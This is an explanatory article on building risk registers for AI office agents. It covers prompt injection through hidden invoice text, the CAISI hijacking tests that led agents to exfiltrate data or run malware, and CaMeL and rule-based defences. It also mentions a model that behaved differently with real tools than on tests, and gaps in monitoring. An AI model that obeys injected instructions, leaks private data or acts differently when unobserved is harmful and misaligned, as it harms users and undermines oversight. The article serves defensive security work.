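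It is also unclear how strongly the incidents support the promotion. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly on Excessive Agency. Invicti says that votes and data fully match only on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which stayed second. Infosecurity Magazine also reports a close match on disclosure. Zenity and Invicti both sell security products, so neither is neutral.

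OWASP says the count of prompt injections is low because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may be true, but incident reports may also record consequences more readily than causes. Suppose the office assistant obeys the white text in an invoice and forwards confidential mail to a stranger. The company will probably find out that the mail left, and may report a disclosure or an agent with too much access. It will learn about the white text only if someone keeps the invoice, suspects it and looks closely. Otherwise, the attack would be counted only under its consequence.

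The ranking fits this explanation fairly well. Misinformation, which is a consequence, is among the most frequent entries in the incident data, although the votes lowered it to seventh overall. But vulnerability databases often record causes, because they exist to describe fixable flaws. Prompt injection could also be rarer than ordinary mistakes. Someone could check by sampling disclosures with complete logs and counting how many began with injected text.

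Until someone does this, the incident data are weak evidence that access matters more than attacks. If reports focus on consequences, entries about what agents do will look more important than those about what attackers do, even when an attack caused the incident. OWASP's advice applies whichever matters more. It recommends assuming that attackers will eventually get past a model's defences, and limiting what the model may do and where its outputs can go.

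### New attacks on the same tools

Experiments can compare old and new attacks more directly, because the experimenters know which attack they used. In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich where agents use tools such as email and online banking. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task but came across text meant to make it do a harmful one. The hijacking succeeded if the agent did the harmful task.

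The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time in the simulated office. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments, though nobody had designed them for those environments.

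The agent's tools were the same for the old and new attacks. A list with the entry "can send email to anyone" would have been correct for both, and blocking outside addresses would have stopped either kind of attack from emailing data to a stranger. But an attack list would also have stayed correct, because all the attacks were forms of prompt injection, which already had an entry in ATLAS. Only the estimate of how well the model resisted went out of date. A company that had written "the model resists 89% of prompt injection attempts" in its risk register would have been badly wrong about the new attacks.

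Such estimates are even less reliable when an attacker can keep trying. On five harmful tasks that CAISI chose, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts at each task raised the average to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so the 80% figure suggests that some attacks kept failing however often the testers tried.

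CAISI also recommends looking at each harmful task separately, because the success rates and the damage differ so much. For example, getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was likely to succeed and very serious. Getting it to send the user's largest files to a stranger, delete them and demand a ransom succeeded less often, but could still do great harm. These success rates are close to the estimates of likelihood that a bare affordance list lacks. A company could use them to decide whether to restrict code execution or outgoing email first, but it would have to measure again when attackers improved.

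New access created new risks in the same tests. CAISI gave the agent a command line, which let it run programs on a simulated user's computer, and tested whether an attacker could exploit it. The agent frequently followed the attacker's instructions. A team that reviewed affordances would have had a reason to examine the command line as soon as somebody connected it, even if the team's list of attacks had not changed.

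Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the 81% figure doesn't show what attackers can do today. Newer Claude models in auto mode withstood every attempt in the Trajectory Labs tests. But progress has been uneven, and NIST found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. NIST also says that security tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to particular targets and defences.

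### Limiting actions with CaMeL

Limits on an agent work only if the attacker can't remove them. In OpenClaw's one-click case, the attacker could switch off the safeguards because the agent's own settings controlled them. CaMeL, a design for protecting agents from prompt injection, puts the controls outside the model's reach. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole job before it sees any untrusted text. A separate model, which can't use tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the actions against fixed rules.

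For the monthly invoices, the program might read the total from each invoice, convert the currencies and email the result to the finance team. White text in an invoice could still make the assistant report a false total, because the total has to come from the invoice. But the text couldn't add a step that forwards the company's mail. CaMeL doesn't need to detect the attack, so new wording shouldn't help the attacker much.

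*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for testing defences against prompt injection, compares fixed attacks with attacks that its software generates. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time and the generated ones 52.4%. With the CaMeL defence, neither kind succeeded. When CaMeL defended other models, both kinds succeeded 1.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

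The argument for limits predicts this result, but the test was a fairly easy one for coping with new attacks. The generated attacks were slightly less effective than the fixed ones against the undefended GPT-4o-mini, so they may have been less dangerous than the attacks CAISI's testers tailored to one model.

When nobody was attacking, CaMeL cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% with no defence to 26.3%. The gap was smaller during attacks, at about 42% without a defence and 25% with CaMeL, because attacks also disrupted the undefended agent's work. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini completed 52.6% of its tasks with CaMeL when there was no attack, so a better model may reduce the loss in completed tasks.

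Part of CaMeL's difficulty comes from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can look at a search result and work out how to use it, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for a result it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the agents needed more detailed tool descriptions, including the exact format of each tool's output, to complete a reasonable share of their tasks. Its authors consider writing these descriptions a modest job that a company does only once for each set of tools.

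Better descriptions won't help with every task, though. The invoices suit CaMeL because the steps are the same each month. A request like "Read the supplier's email and do what it asks" doesn't suit it, because the right steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see. If the company wants the office assistant to handle such requests, it has to loosen that limit or have an employee approve the steps.

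## Combining the two in one risk register

A company that limits its agent's access still has to test those limits, which requires knowing how attackers work. It can keep both kinds of information in one risk register by describing every risk in four parts: the cause (who or what starts it), the entry point (how it reaches the agent), the affordance it uses, and the harm that results. In the case of the invoice with the white text, an attacker (cause) uses an attachment in the shared mailbox (entry point) to get the assistant to send email (affordance), which leaks confidential messages (harm). In the case of the lost contract, the assistant guesses wrong (cause) about an employee's vague request to tidy a folder (entry point) and runs code (affordance), and the file is lost (harm). Attack lists sort risks mainly by cause and entry point, while affordance lists sort them by affordance.

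NIST's guide divides a risk in a similar way, into a threat source, the threat event it starts, the vulnerability that event exploits, and the resulting impact. It has no separate part for affordances. The closest concept is a "predisposing condition", a standing fact about a system that makes harm more or less likely, such as having no connection to outside networks.

NIST also separates the likelihood that a threat event starts from the likelihood that it then does harm. Suppose the company expects a 30% chance of receiving a malicious invoice this year, and a 50% chance that such an invoice would make the agent leak confidential mail. The chance of a leak this way is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If the mail server starts rejecting outside addresses, the 30% stays the same and the 50% falls close to zero, at least for leaks by email. The company estimates the 30% from what it knows about attackers,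 and the 50% mostly from what it knows about its own agent.

### Whether the order still matters

Once every risk has four parts, a spreadsheet can sort the register by any of them. The order matters earlier, while people are filling in the register, because sorting can't reveal risks they left out.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three safety engineering methods to the same scenario, a coding agent at work inside an AI company. One method treats the company's published policies as a plan and looks for missing responsibilities. With it, they found that somebody had authority to expand an agent's use before an audit, but the policies named nobody with authority to cut it back. Another method starts from losses and unsafe commands. With this one, they identified the risk that staff would shut an agent down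 too late because an alert had reached them slowly. The last method looks at how everyday work varies. Using it, they found that reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code may check that the two match instead of judging the code independently.

The analyses overlapped somewhat, since more than one identified slow monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues worked out these possible hazards from public documents and haven't confirmed that any of them occurs at a real company. They note that different analysts would probably have found different hazards, so the choice of method may not explain all of the variation. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which would be to give one team an attack list and another an affordance list for the same agent.

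### A register with twelve cells

The office assistant's company can make sure it considers both affordances and causes by listing every pairing of the two. Four affordances and three causes make 12 cells. The table gives one example for each and shows whether MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents have a matching entry.

| Affordance | An attacker | The assistant's own failure | A faulty tool |
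|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the mailbox | Hidden text makes it look for password-reset links. In both lists. | It copies a salary letter into its notes while looking for invoices. OWASP only. | The mail search returns only 50 results, so it misses some invoices. In neither. |
| Searching the web | A web page makes it put confidential figures into a search. In both lists. | It searches for a client's name together with unpublished contract terms. OWASP only. | The search service returns last month's exchange rates. In neither. |
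| Sending email | Hidden text makes it forward confidential mail to a stranger. In both lists. | It picks the wrong Maria from the address book and sends the total to a supplier. OWASP only. | The mail connector reports an error after sending, so it sends the total again and finance pays twice. In neither. |
| Running code | Hidden text makes it wipe a project folder. In both lists. | It deletes the only copy of a contract as a duplicate. OWASP only. | A backup command reports success but copies nothing, and the script then deletes the originals. In neither. |

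MITRE and OWASP didn't make these matches, and some are debatable. All four "OWASP only" cells match OWASP's Tool Misuse, but the salary letter is a weak fit. The web search attack matches ATLAS only if searching counts as sending data out. A register with several risks in each cell would look less tidy.

The column for faulty tools is the most useful here, because a team relying on the two attack lists would probably have left it out. OWASP's supply-chain entry covers unverified tools, but a trusted mail connector can also break. (The table puts tampered tools under attackers, whereas ARC counts them as tool malfunctions.) ARC's draft register does cover the old exchange rates, under unreliable websites, but most of its risks from inadequate tools concern security problems such as weak authentication.

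The layout also shows which risks a control addresses. Limiting an affordance tends to address the risks across a row, whatever their cause, while a measure that deals with a cause, such as a filter for hidden text or a better model, addresses the risks down a column.

### From a cell to a control

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get from a risk to a rule that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment when it emails the colleague about the change, even though nobody attacked the agent and each of its tools worked.

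Doshi and colleagues start with what the people involved value, such as privacy, and identify a possible loss for each value. They derive a requirement from each loss, then a precise rule from each requirement. A rule can block an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or allow it only if the user confirms. Separate software checks each tool call against the rules, so the agent can't ignore them.

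For the email to the wrong Maria, the loss is that a supplier learns what the company pays its competitors. The requirement is that monthly totals reach the finance team and nobody outside the company. The resulting rules might be:

- Block any message from the assistant to an outside address.
- Require one message to the finance team for each finished job.
- Allow that message without approval.
- Ask an employee to confirm a message to any other colleague.

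The block also stops the attack in the neighbouring cell, where hidden text makes the assistant forward mail to a stranger. The confirmation is the weakest of the four, since people often approve things without reading them. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends building each approval request from the underlying tool call. An employee would then see the real address and attachments instead of the agent's own description, which an attacker could make misleading.

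The failed backup needs a different kind of rule. No script may remove the last copy of a file, so the file server blocks permanent deletions from the assistant's account and keeps any file the assistant deletes for another 30 days. This rule also works for the mistaken duplicate and the malicious wipe. Somebody should also delete a dummy file every month and try to restore it, because the failed backup risk comes from a tool that reports success when it has failed.

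Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model of an agent's tools, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without rules, the software quickly found cases where private data reached an outside email address. It found none once the rules were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The guarantee applies to the formal model, and a real system would also need reliable labels showing which data are private. Getting those labels from outside suppliers may be harder than writing the rules.

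### The cost of crossing everything

Crossing harms as well would make the register very long. ARC's 13 capabilities, three failure modes and nine hazards make 351 combinations (13 × 3 × 9), or 540 if its four components and three design elements are included. Assessing the 351 at ten minutes each would take more than 58 hours for a single agent. Even the office assistant, with seven capabilities, has 189 combinations.

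Many of these combinations are meaningless, as Khoo and colleagues acknowledge. It is hard to see how a broken file tool would produce hate speech, for example. Their draft register lists 28 capability risks, but more than 28 of the 351 combinations may be real, because one risk can lead to several hazards. NIST similarly warns about pairing every threat with one vulnerability, because there can be too many of both and the pairing tends to dictate how detailed the entries are.

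The 12-cell register stays small because the team crosses only two of the four parts and writes the entry point and the harm inside each cell. However, one vivid example in a cell can lead the team to overlook others. For example, the table omits that an attacker who controls the assistant's email could also commit fraud in the company's name. A team could use ARC's nine hazards as a quick checklist within each cell, but it would still have to check separately for dangerous combinations of affordances, such as the lethal trifecta, because these span several rows.

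### Schemes that already mix the parts

Microsoft published its first taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society, so it can include accidents, which ATLAS leaves out. It also separates failures that are new with agents from those already known in other AI systems. This second distinction shows an experienced team which failures it may not have met before, but doesn't help it find the risks of a particular agent.

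The June 2026 update adds seven categories, based on a year of mock attacks on agents in use. Like OWASP's entries, they name different parts of a risk. Supply chain compromise is an entry point, while goal hijacking happens to the agent. Another category covers visual attacks, such as text too small for a person to read, on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Microsoft added it because such agents had moved from research into products, so here a new affordance led to a new entry in a list of failures.

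The mock attacks also support keeping an inventory of affordances. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the agent's tools or design, which the testers could often learn just by asking the agent. Microsoft calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and advises builders to ask whether each failure could occur in their own system, and under what conditions. To answer that, builders need to know what the system can reach.

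Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI takes its method from nuclear power and spaceflight. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, from PRA for AI, has four main categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains (the people, institutions or ecosystems that suffer the harm). Unlike ARC, it separates skill from access. The ability to use software tools is a capability, while the tools available are an affordance.

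Assessors work in both directions. They can start with the office assistant's access to a server and ask what harm might follow, or start with an employee's privacy and ask what might expose a salary. The second question leads them to check the mailbox and also the assistant's notes, which they could easily miss if they reviewed only its tools. No main category covers who initiates a harm, so assessors consider attackers only when they trace how a harm could come about.

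*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and to record their assumptions. This is sensible when there are few past cases to count. The method is meant for advanced general-purpose systems that could harm whole societies, and it would be a lot of work to apply to a simple system, such as an assistant that adds up invoices.

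System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method in Carlucci and colleagues' study that starts from losses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the steps. Analysts identify losses and the hazardous states that lead to them, then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Next they look for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally for the circumstances that could produce those actions. A loss can occur even when every component works properly, as happened with the calendar agent.

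*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways in which a control action can go wrong. Applied to the assistant's monthly email, it gives these risks:

| Problem with the action | What happens to the monthly total |
|---|---|
| Absent | The assistant never sends it, and suppliers go unpaid. |
| Incorrect | It sends the wrong figure. |
| Mistimed | It sends the total before the last invoice arrives. |
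| Out of sequence | It sends the total before converting the currencies. |
| Prolonged | It keeps sending the same total. |
| Stopped early | It sends only part of the breakdown. |

Attack lists and affordance lists both tend to omit the risk that an agent fails to send an email it should have sent, because neither gives a team much reason to think about an agent that does nothing.

### Choosing limits from a model's mistakes

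None of these schemes settles which affordances to restrict first. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes using the errors a model makes on tests that resemble its intended job. The organization runs the tests, works out which affordances and permissions the model would need to carry out its wrong answers, and removes those that the correct answer doesn't need.

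In Pistillo and colleagues' example, an intelligence agency's assistant has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. One wrong answer is to mark all those lines as unclassified and use them, and another is to use them without any marking. The right answer is to leave them out, propose markings and refer them to a human reviewer. They list ten permissions that the wrong answers might require, and they remove two that the right answer doesn't need: editing the notes to add markings, and writing summaries from unmarked lines.

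This could supply some of the evidence about likelihood that affordance lists lack. Suppose the office assistant's company runs 200 mock invoice jobs, and the assistant sends the total to a supplier in six of them. The job requires sending the total only to the finance team, so the company blocks all other addresses and records a rough error rate of 3% in its register. Suppose the assistant also adds up the invoices wrongly in 12 jobs. The company can't prevent this by removing permissions, because the assistant needs the same ones to produce a correct total. It has to check the result instead, perhaps with a script that repeats the sum.

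Pistillo and colleagues wrote the classification question as an illustration and report no results from a model. They acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic or incomplete, and that a model may notice it is being tested. A model may also choose the right answer in a multiple-choice test but act differently with real tools, as Mythos 5 did in simulations of the British incident. Mock jobs with working tools would therefore provide better evidence than multiple-choice questions. Some of the mock invoices should contain hidden instructions, because ordinary invoices reveal only mistakes.

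### Which order suits which team

A company that deploys an agent should usually start with affordances, because it controls the agent's access and each row of the register leads directly to a decision about that access. It should then go through a list of attacks to check whether each limit would hold if someone deliberately tried to get around it.

The monitoring team is better off sorting the same register by cause and entry point, because it has to trace logged events back to where they began. Microsoft found that gradual attacks, in which no single step looked suspicious, were very effective and hard to detect without analysing the whole session. The team still needs the company's list of affordances to know which logs should exist.

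A developer that sells a model to many customers can't list all the tools those customers will connect to it, so it has to start from severe harms and the skills they require. For the agents it runs itself, it should start from what they can access, like any other deployer. Carlucci and colleagues point out that capability tests can't reveal problems in how a company supervises its agents. For example, a company may upgrade its model overnight while its monitoring still suits the old one, or a monitor may flag a code change only after the company has merged it. Controls can also weaken gradually as staff grant exceptions and switch off alerts that rarely find anything. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to permissions, and how long it takes someone to act on an alert.
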